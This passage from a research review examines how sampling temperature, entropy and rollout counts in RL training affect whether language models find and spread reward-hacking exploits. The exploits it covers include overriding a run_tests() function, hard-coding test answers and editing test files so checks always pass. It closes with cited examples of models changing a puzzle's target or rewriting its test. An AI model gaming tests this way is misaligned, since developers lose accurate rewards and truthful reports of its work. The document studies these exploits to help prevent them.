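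A higher temperature doesn't necessarily help. If the software applies the temperature before truncating, the more likely token still has a probability of 95.5% at a temperature of 1.5, so truncation still removes the other token. That token survives only when the temperature exceeds about 1.56. Training runs do use truncation. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, and *T1* combined top-p with its higher temperature.

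### Entropy and what its average hides

Researchers usually track how spread out a policy is by its entropy. At one position in a text this is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

and the usual measure averages it over all positions in many rollouts. It is zero if the model always puts all its probability on one token. A choice between two equally likely tokens gives 0.69, and the choice between 99% and 1% gives 0.056.

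Average entropy is a poor measure of how likely any one exploit is. Suppose a 500-token program has one position where an unusual token leads to the exploit, and this token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The exploit becomes a thousand times as likely, but average entropy rises by less than 0.00002. Most of the average comes from other positions. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) cites an analysis in which only a minority of tokens had high entropy. These tend to be points where the reasoning could branch, but an exploit may start where the model is almost certain of the next token.

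Still, a large fall in entropy is a warning that rare outputs in general are disappearing, and such falls are common. The same work describes an empirical relationship between reward and entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to a given run. Reward rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ when no entropy is left. On this curve, a policy gains reward by giving up variety.

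*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports entropy for several versions of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one version that failed to stop entropy from falling, the average was 0.080 at step 50, 0.036 at step 100 and 0.018 at step 350. If every position were a choice between two tokens, the less likely token would have a probability of about 1.6% at step 50 and 0.26% at step 350. An exploit that needs three such tokens would become about 200 times rarer. A run that missed it in the first 50 steps could therefore be much less likely to find it later.

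The reward for finding the exploit may shrink too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* describes the same pattern as the earlier three-action example: a better but rare token falls behind familiar good ones and grows only once they are close to saturation. The rare token recovers only if it scores higher than the familiar ones, so if an exploit merely passes, finding it late matters mainly on problems that the model still fails.

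However, entropy doesn't always fall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses unclipped training on spurious rewards, which don't track correctness. In its simplified example, a single probability $\beta$ sets how lopsided the policy is. Entropy falls on average if $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises if the policy is more lopsided than that.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't stop the decline

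Wang and colleagues changed the temperature of all rollouts in ordinary GRPO to test whether hotter sampling keeps the policy varied. The curves moved slightly, but entropy fell steadily at both high and low temperatures.

They then added 64 temperature-adjusted samples to each batch of 4,096 rollouts and separated successes from failures. Successes sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while failures sampled at a high temperature made it fall faster than in plain GRPO. Low temperatures reversed both effects. A likely reason is that sampling at a high temperature produces more unusual outputs of both kinds. Reinforcing an unusual success moves probability away from the most likely outputs, while penalising an unusual failure moves it back towards them. Plain GRPO does both at once, so the effects largely cancel.

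SCOPE-RL adds a few samples, all successful, drawn at a temperature of up to 1.2 when entropy is below a target and as low as 0.8 when it is above. These extra samples make up less than 2% of the batch. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 54.8% with a target entropy of 0.5, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. Targets of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0 all gave between 53.0% and 53.5%, so a higher entropy target did not always improve accuracy.

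SCOPE-RL also preserved rare correct answers better than GRPO did. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 80.0% of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at least once in 1,024 attempts. GRPO lowered this to 73.3%, while SCOPE-RL raised it to 86.7%. Each change amounts to only two problems, but GRPO caused a similar loss in the earlier comparisons with evolution strategies.

SCOPE-RL works only because it omits importance weighting, a standard correction that scales each sample by how likely the ordinary policy is to write it, relative to the policy that actually wrote it. When Wang and colleagues added this correction, entropy fell again. The correction also matters for high-temperature sampling in general. In the three-token example, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 produces the exploit 89 times as often, but full importance weighting gives each occurrence 1/89 of the weight. The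 run would discover the exploit sooner but wouldn't reinforce it any faster on average. *Let it Calm* (2025) adds that large importance weights can destabilize training, so the sampling distribution has to stay close to the policy.

Entropy bonuses are hard to set. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, found that with the same bonus coefficient, entropy still fell in training on mathematics data but grew too much on mathematics and code. Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more in one update, was more stable. In *SCOPE-RL*, a small bonus made almost no difference to accuracy, and one five times as large lowered it from 51.6% to 47.2%.

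*EEPO* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed within the first few steps of GRPO, even with an entropy bonus ten times what an earlier recipe recommended. It argues that a bonus or a higher temperature flattens the whole distribution but doesn't change which kind of answer is most common. The paper instead samples half of a group of outputs, makes those outputs temporarily less likely in a copy of the model, and samples the other half from that copy. With Qwen2.5-3B, this method averaged 26.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.0% for GRPO alone. Tuned versions of GRPO averaged 21.5% with a higher temperature, 23.2% with more rollouts and 23.9% with a larger entropy bonus. A procedure like this should also make an exploit easier to find, since it pushes the second half of the group away from the usual honest solution.

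### Mixed temperatures and forced branches

A developer can limit the damage from high-temperature sampling by using it for only some of the rollouts in each group. Zhuang and colleagues sampled each prompt at five temperatures: 1.0 and four values between 1.8 and 2.1. Accuracy matched that of the best single temperature, although four of the five values were too high to work alone. When the four higher values were between 2.8 and 3.1 instead, accuracy was 0.51 rather than 0.56. The rollouts at 1.0 presumably kept training going while the others explored. The experiments covered only 1.5-billion-parameter models.

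*TGRL* (2026) also samples a colder and a hotter subgroup for every prompt and compares their average rewards to estimate whether extra exploration helps on that prompt. If an exploit is very rare, even the hotter subgroup would usually not contain it, so the comparison would mostly measure how much the higher temperature lowers the reward of honest answers.

Other methods choose where in the text to explore. Kim and No (2026) studied the first token of an answer, such as "First" or "Let", in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the most likely first token a probability of 65% and the twentieth most likely only 0.0013%. Yet when the researchers forced answers to begin with the twentieth token, 85.4% were correct, compared with 87.7% for the most likely token. A temperature of 2 would raise the twentieth token's probability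 only to about 0.18%, so a group of eight answers would include one that begins with it 1.4% of the time.

The method picks each answer's first token uniformly from the model's top candidates, then samples the rest normally, without added noise. With 20 candidates, the twentieth would have a 5% chance of being picked, almost 4,000 times its original probability. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four harder benchmarks was 43.8% with this method, compared with 37.6% under GRPO.

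In *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) also force branches later in the text. Where the next token is uncertain, their algorithm tries several tokens, continues each branch for a short distance, and drops branches that stay too similar to their parent. This raised GRPO's accuracy on the Countdown number puzzles from 65.9% to 70.9%. But the algorithm opens a branch only if the alternative token's probability exceeds a minimum and is not too far below that of the most likely token. With ordinary thresholds, it would never branch to a token with 1% probability when another has 99%.

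Whether such methods help the model find an exploit therefore depends on where the exploit's unlikely tokens are. The redefinition of `run_tests()` comes at the end of a program, where the model would almost certainly stop instead. First-token exploration would help only if an unusual opening made that ending more likely. Methods that raise the temperature only at uncertain positions would miss the redefinition. *Let it Calm* studies annealed decoding, which would also miss it because it starts an answer at a high temperature and lowers it along the way.

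### Hundreds of rollouts per prompt

More rollouts increase the chance of finding rare outputs without making the outputs any worse. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, also argue that large groups make each update more reliable. They consider a single choice of token and one update from $N$ samples. Sampled correct tokens get reward $R_c \ge 0$, sampled wrong ones get $R_w \le 0$, and unsampled tokens get 0. If $Q$ is the total probability of all correct tokens, it changes by

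$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)(1-Q)A + (S - R_w)\,Q\,B + S\big(Q\,U_{\text{wrong}} - (1-Q)\,U_{\text{correct}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $A$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens, and $B$ is the same sum for the sampled wrong tokens. $U_{\text{correct}}$ and $U_{\text{wrong}}$ are the corresponding sums for unsampled tokens. $S$ is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability.

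The first term comes from raising sampled correct tokens and the second from lowering sampled wrong ones. Only the third term can be negative. When $S$ is positive, the update lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, including correct ones, and $Q$ can fall if much of the unsampled probability is on a few correct tokens. This term disappears when $S$ is zero, and centring rewards on the group's average, as GRPO does, moves $S$ toward zero.

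It also shrinks as $N$ grows. A token with probability $p$ contributes, on average,

$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

to the unsampled sums. For a token at 1%, going from 16 to 512 samples cuts this about 146-fold. For a token at one in a million it hardly changes, because 512 samples almost never include that token. Such a token's contribution was negligible anyway, so the total probability of correct tokens can grow reliably while the rare one remains undiscovered. If we count any rewarded output as correct, the result covers exploits too, but it promises growth only for honest and exploiting outputs combined.

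Liu and colleagues then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt.

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
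| 512 rollouts per prompt | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups also used the hardware more efficiently, generating about twice as many samples per second. With 512 rollouts, 62% of samples came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% with 16 rollouts.

The gains are consistent but small, and the runs differed in more than group size. The 512-rollout runs used a quarter as many prompts per step and, following the paper's scaling rule, a learning rate about 2.8 times as high. The researchers tested no group sizes between the two. On a few benchmarks, performance didn't improve steadily at either size, and they suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some hard problems.

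### Diminishing returns from larger groups

In 2026, Lee and colleagues responded to BroRL by comparing four group sizes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, where the original model scored 40.2%.

| Rollouts per prompt | Accuracy | Tokens used (millions) | Points gained per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
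| 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 47.0% | 22.0 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 | 0.06 |

Their theoretical objection is that, by BroRL's own formula, covering very unlikely answers takes an impractical number of rollouts, because $(1-p)^N$ falls slowly when $p$ is small. They propose adding a short hint, such as "Generating functions", to some training prompts, which can make a rare approach common enough to sample. With eight rollouts, this reached 48.9%. A hint that drew attention to the tests could presumably make an exploit common enough to sample too.

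The drop at 64 rollouts is weaker evidence than the falling gain per token. The paper lists a single random seed, and its runs used only four prompts per step. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger groups raised final accuracy under both methods it compared. I think extra rollouts usually help but become an inefficient way to find rare outputs as their number grows.

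The way GRPO computes its update is another reason for diminishing returns. A lone success among $N$ rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{N-1}$, but the update then averages over all $N$. If the exploit has a very small probability $p$ and everything else fails, the average push toward it per group is therefore about $p\sqrt{N-1}$. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts multiplies the sampling by 32 but raises the push only about sixfold, from $3.9p$ to $22.6p$. Splitting the 512 rollouts into 32 groups of 16, each with its own update, would give 32 times the push of one group of 16. For the same total number of rollouts, one very large group is no more likely to discover the exploit than many small ones, and under GRPO it reinforces the exploit less.

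### Few direct tests on reward hacking

Almost all of this evidence concerns correct answers. Few experiments vary the training temperature or an entropy bonus and then measure reward hacking. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs that vary the learning rate, the order of prompts, the size of the model and the number of rollouts, but not the temperature. The number of rollouts ranged from 16 to 64, and hacking began earlier in larger groups.

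*Countdown-Code* compares temperatures only after training. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack did so in 96.3% of outputs under greedy decoding and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The hacking rate of a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone barely changed with temperature. The 7-billion-parameter model's drop makes sense because the exploit had become its most likely output, and a higher temperature shifts probability towards less likely outputs. So although a higher temperature can help a model discover an exploit, it can also make the exploit slightly less frequent once the model has learned it.

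*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested entropy regularization during training on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models moved through small text-based grid worlds in which the visible reward differed from a hidden safety score. Training widened the gap between the two, and neither entropy regularization nor prompts that encouraged exploration fixed this. However, these models were already good at collecting the visible reward, and they failed to find the safe behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that extra entropy may not remove a common exploit, but it doesn't establish whether extra entropy helps a model discover a rare one.

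A direct test could use the coding tasks from Deng and colleagues and change only the temperature, say from 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.2, with no truncation. It would need to record the first rewarded exploit separately from the onset of hacking. If sampling is the main obstacle, the first rewarded exploit should come much earlier at 1.2. Onset might move less, because the exploit still has to be reinforced many times and a higher temperature makes each attempt to write it more likely to fail.

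## How rare can an exploit be and still take over a training run?

To measure how an exploit's base rate affects its spread, researchers need to know that rate, which is hard when an exploit can take many forms. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a loophole whose uses a program can count exactly. The model earns a bonus, never mentioned in the prompt, for using one ordinary word, such as "silver".

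Prime Intellect sells model training as a service, and the same post offers free credits for experiments like these. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such experiments are cheap and informative.

### Six words in a forest story

The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

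| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above about 1%, each doubling of the base rate saved three to five steps. If that pattern had continued below 1%, "Tuesday" would have reached 50% by about step 35. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flatter for rare words, which fits "ocean" and "copper" but not "Tuesday".

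The words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story, though. "Copper" fits easily, as a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed how often the model used the other words the company tracked. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other words by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up 20 and "seven" up 12, as the model moved from fairy tales towards more specific adventure stories. Some of the delay may come from having to change the story so that the word fits.

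The lowest base rates are also imprecise. They match one, two and three hits in 640 samples, which would be five batches of 128. The sample size is inferred from the percentages, but the other three rates also match whole numbers of hits in 640. If it is right, the 95% confidence interval for "Tuesday" is about 0.004% to 0.87%, and there are too few hits to tell which of the three words was rarest.

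### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes that a low base rate slows an exploit down, but that no rate is low enough to make it safe. The theory for exact gradients supports this for unlimited training, at least for simple softmax policies. But real runs are limited, and the keyword data cover only exploits that the model samples regularly. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, or 20 times in a run of 12,800 stories. A word with a base rate of one in a million would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that length.

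A more natural loophole gives a similar result. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda built a coding environment on problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, with the same loophole as the earlier coding example. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace that function. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its outputs, about 1 in 1,100. With 256 rollouts per step, that is one such output every four or five steps, almost as often as "Tuesday".

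In every unmodified run in this environment, exploits outnumbered correct programs within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but still replaced the test function. The starting rate of 0.09% includes failed attempts, so rewarded exploits must have been even rarer at first.

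Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence on where a practical limit might lie. They call the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step the exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,a$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is the rate at which the starting model produces a given junk answer, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. In each of the 12 main runs where a junk answer took off, the first to take off had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate $a$ in only six of those runs and the highest production rate $\hat p$ in only two.

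No answer with a starting exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps of these main runs. That cutoff seems to reflect the run length more than a true minimum, because the time to takeoff was roughly proportional to one over exposure. In the unmodified model, all 14 kinds of junk answer together would have an exposure below 0.03, even if the judge accepted every one. If an answer at 1.92 needs at most 300 steps, then by the same rule an answer at 0.03 would need up to about 19,000. This extrapolation may not hold, because the policy would change greatly over so many steps.

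Even 1.92 was not a firm limit. In some later runs, the researchers gave the model only two kinds of junk answer. In three of these runs, the second kind to take off had a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46, and it had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the second kind more often, so it still earned an above-average reward once the first kind made up most of each group.

"Tuesday" nearly took over from a much lower exposure of about 0.2. The settings probably explain part of the difference. The keyword runs used a learning rate 100 times as high as Lyu and colleagues did, so each hit may have moved the model further. A threshold measured in hits per step therefore doesn't carry over between set-ups.

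The lowest starting rate here that led to a clear takeover is thus about 1 in 1,100, roughly 900 times as common as one in a million. Testing lower rates need not be expensive. Prime Intellect reports that a 100-step run costs $0.64. At one in a million, the first hit would take on average about 78 times as many stories as that run, or roughly $50 at the same price. The researchers could estimate a rate that low from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a hit.

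### Competition with the honest task

Exposure doesn't settle the outcome either. On easy problems, some junk answers in Lyu and colleagues' runs started with exposures as high as 9.4 and never took off. Prime Intellect also found that the honest task matters as much as the exploit. For this test the model wrote short texts under rules such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences, with a hidden bonus for "silver". The reward combined the two parts:

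$$R = (1-w)\,V + w\,H$$

where $V$ is the score for following the rules, $H$ is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. The company kept the prompt the same and changed only how it calculated $V$.

| How the rules counted | Score for following them | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every rule must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
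| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The bonus word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model or already solved, and more slowly when the model could still improve at it. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is large, but a difference of a few steps could be chance, given how much onset varies between identical runs in other experiments.

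Prime Intellect explains this as two rewards competing for a limited amount of learning. One mechanism is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the word "silver" adds 0.1 to the reward and appears in one of 16 texts. If all the texts score the same on the rules, that text has an advantage of 3.87, and a smaller bonus would give the same result. If the rest of the reward varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.47 to the advantage on average. Without this division, the word's average advantage would be the same in both cases, but other differences between the texts could still obscure it.

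The company also added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but this helped the exploit. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible task harder while the hidden bonus remained available. A rule meant to block an exploit can encourage it if the penalty for breaking the rule is smaller than the reward from the exploit.

The finding about solved tasks doesn't apply to every loophole. The bonus for "silver" is added to the reward for following the rules, so it still raises the total when every text scores 1.0. A program that replaces `run_tests()` earns no more than one that passes the tests legitimately, so this exploit adds no reward on problems that the model always solves.

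Including easier problems can therefore protect against loopholes of this kind, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that it can also reduce hacking in the LeetCode environment.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the competition more directly. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems where the model could rewrite the test function. When they replaced medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi kept solving problems honestly. Llama solved fewer and still ended up hacking.

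They then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, hacking took over earlier when the limit was lower. Correct programs were apparently holding the exploit back, and this is stronger evidence for that than changing the problems, because the starting model and its starting hack rate stay the same.

These runs also show that the starting rate of attempted exploits can be a misleading guide to how many earn a reward. From the first step, many rollouts tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because the model wrote real tests that its own wrong program couldn't pass. Over roughly the first ten steps, these attempts became less common and honest solutions more common. After about step 25, the model was writing test functions that only printed something, and these succeeded and took over.

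Competition may only delay an exploit that earns more reward than honest work, as in the earlier three-action example. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show the same delay when honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a rare exploit always succeeds. But with small groups of samples, some runs adopt the exploit early because they happen to draw it in the first few steps, even where a run trained on the exact gradient would still favor honest work after the same amount of training.

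### The same starting model, different onsets

Deng and colleagues provide the most evidence on timing, from 325 runs that cover 33 training recipes and over 19.3 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes. In the overwrite loophole, the model can define its own `run_tests()`, as in Wong, Engels and Nanda's environment. In the lazy loophole, the grader also accepts a program that passes only the examples shown in the prompt, so the model can hard-code those answers.

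Hacking onset is the point where half of a model's rollouts are hacks. Some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took much longer to reach onset, while others that rarely hacked at first quickly learned to. This conflicts with the simplest sampling account, on which a higher initial rate should lead to an earlier onset. Runs from the same starting model also had very different onsets when the researchers changed only the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the problems.

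The learning rate may have decided whether onset happened. With a rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, the error in predicting onset was exactly zero, both for the simulator and for a prediction from other real runs. When a run never reaches onset, the researchers record its last step as the onset, so most likely none of the ten runs at the lower rate reached it.

The earlier onset with more rollouts per prompt fits the sampling account. However, raising the number per prompt from 16 to 64 also raised the total per step from 256 to 1,024. Onset is measured in steps, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean the exploit took over after fewer rollouts.

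To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using patterns learned from a few real runs. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacks on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset of eight recipes for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of predictions from five real runs.

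They then used SimHack to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. One of the standard orders put the most hack-prone problems first, so the gain over an ordinary random order may be smaller. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, when the model has already discovered a hack and there are few honest successes to compete with it.

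These results show that sampling alone can't explain when hacking takes over. The model must first produce a rewarded exploit, and the chance of that depends on the base rate of exploits and the number of rollouts. After that, how quickly hacking takes over depends on how much each rewarded exploit changes the model, how well honest answers score on the same problems, and how far a hack learned on one problem spreads to others.

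The lazy loophole also shows that the form of an exploit that is most common at first needn't be the one that spreads. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, faulty attempts at a real solution were relatively common early on, and obvious hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding eventually dominated, perhaps because the same trick works on every problem, while each faulty algorithm applies to only one.

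SimHack provides little information about exploits that never appear in outputs sampled before training. It estimates starting probabilities from those outputs and replaces a rate of zero with a small positive number. The simulator would start from the same value whether the real rate was one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

### Estimating rates too small to count

EleutherAI tried to measure the probability of very rare exploits with importance sampling. This method draws samples from a second distribution in which exploits are more common, then corrects for the difference with importance weights. Here, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that might lead to an exploit, then let it finish. For $m$ attempts at one problem, the estimate is

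$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the opening, $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model writes that opening, and $q(y_i)$ is its probability under the second distribution. The openings came from a copy of the model that EleutherAI had fine-tuned to give exploitative answers.

The study used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to teach GPT-OSS-20b coding exploits, and the prompts contained hints about each loophole. The rise in exploit rates therefore doesn't show how fast reinforcement learning would spread the exploits. But EleutherAI also counted exploits without the added openings at several points in training, so it could check the estimates.

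| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the observed rate was 2.9 in 10,000 and the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The observed figure rests on only two exploits, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. In a run of 2,048,000 rollouts, the estimated rate would give 0.006 exploits and the observed rate almost 600. A developer who relied on the estimate would therefore expect the run to miss a loophole that it would almost certainly sample. (The impossible 140% at checkpoint 76 shows how noisy the estimates were in the other direction.)

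The formula is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong with a limited number of samples. Suppose a model reaches an exploit through deliberate reasoning once in a billion outputs and through an innocent mistake once in 10,000. If nearly all the chosen openings express an intention to cheat, the samples will include the first route but almost never the second. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. When a sample does take the second route, its weight is so large that the estimate can jump.

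EleutherAI's early exploits fit this explanation. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". They found none in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most of the early exploits therefore looked accidental. A word search is a crude test of intention, but a program that fools the tests gets the same advantage whether or not the model intended it, so a useful base rate has to include both accidental and deliberate exploits.

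*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from versions of the model steered towards harmful behavior. This covers more possibilities than computing the probability of one handcrafted output, but a similar method for estimating exploit rates would still have to include accidental exploits.

Changes in the estimates were more useful than their absolute values. From the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI could perfectly separate six cases in which an exploit rate later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't. But eight of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to recognize which model had trained on them. EleutherAI didn't test the harder problem of predicting which loopholes will spread within a single reinforcement learning run.

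## Why do some models never learn an exploit that is open to them?

Many models finish training without exploiting a loophole that was open throughout. The exploit may have been too rare to sample. It may also have appeared but lost out to honest solutions that earned as much reward, or training may have stopped before it became common. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who tried to get a model to hack, failed, and then looked for what was missing.

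### Two files and two rewards

*Countdown-Code* uses the Countdown number puzzle from the evolution strategies experiments. The model gets two Python files. `solution.py` lists the numbers and the target and has a blank for an arithmetic expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files, so it can rewrite the puzzle or the check.

The researchers calculate two rewards for each output. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the model trains on this plus a reward for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, and it is not used in training. An output that earns the proxy reward but not the true one is a hack, so the researchers can count hacks exactly without asking another model to judge them.

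Of eight 3-to-8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models trained with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same loopholes were open to them.

The published settings imply 120,000 to 160,000 rollouts per run, depending on whether the 1,000 validation problems are part of the 4,000 training problems. An exploit with a constant probability of 1 in 100,000 per rollout would have at least a 70% chance of appearing in such a run. At 1 in a million, the chance would be at most 15%. Six models could easily have trained without producing a single hack, but only if hacks were initially about that rare.

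### A small dose of hacking

The researchers then fine-tuned the six models before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test it returned, as a developer without the true reward might do. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the check or made it always return True.

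After this fine-tuning, hacking rates were still close to zero, but several models began using the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Hacking rates peaked at 80–90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B ended above 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout. The difference therefore came from the hacking examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

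So few examples could be enough because GRPO can reinforce hacks that appear in only a few rollouts. If the fine-tuned model hacked at the same rate as in its training data, a step with 256 rollouts would contain about three hacks. The examples also came from puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve. If the model learned to hack on puzzles it couldn't solve, its hacks would tend to appear in groups with few honest successes, where they get the largest advantage.

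The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it didn't hack at first because it rarely sampled hacks, rather than because honest solutions outcompeted them. The fine-tuning data contained more than 15,000 honest solutions, which should have made honest success more common too, yet hacking still became dominant. Without the hacking examples, the model's true reward levelled off at about 0.78. Hacks would still have earned reward on the remaining fifth of the puzzles, so honest solutions hadn't removed the incentive to hack.

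Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain, because it had the same fine-tuning data and still hardly ever hacked. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible, but they didn't test this. After fine-tuning on the examples, Llama 3.1 8B may have sampled hacks less often than the Qwen models did, or the hacks it sampled may have failed.

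### Proportion matters as well as number

A further test kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks, using three models of about 3 billion parameters. In all three models, hacking started later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%.

| Model | Final hacking rate after 5% hacks | After 10% or 20% hacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
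| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20% after the larger fine-tuning set, which contained nearly 190 hacks. Here it reached 80% after a set with only 100, so the number of hacks can't be the only factor. The smaller set had a higher proportion of hacks, but it also gave the model far less practice at honest solutions, so the rarity of hacks and competition from honest solutions could both have mattered. The test included only small models, so it doesn't show whether a larger dose would have worked on Llama 3.1 8B.

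Qwen2.5-3B points towards competition. Without any fine-tuning it had reached a hacking rate of about 60%, three times its rate after fine-tuning on data with 5% hacks. A plausible reason is that the 1,900 honest examples helped the model solve puzzles more than the 100 hacks encouraged it to cheat. (The comparison is across two experiments, so other differences could contribute.)

### Which loophole a model finds

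Qwen2.5-3B without fine-tuning and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B also settled on different exploits. The 3B model changed the target in all of its hacks and never edited the test file. The 7B model rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done.

In one example, the puzzle is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 3B model tries several expressions, suggests that the puzzle might contain an error, and changes the target to 175, the value of its last expression. The 7B model also fails to reach 57. It then reasons that it can override the test, makes the check always return True, and leaves the expression empty.

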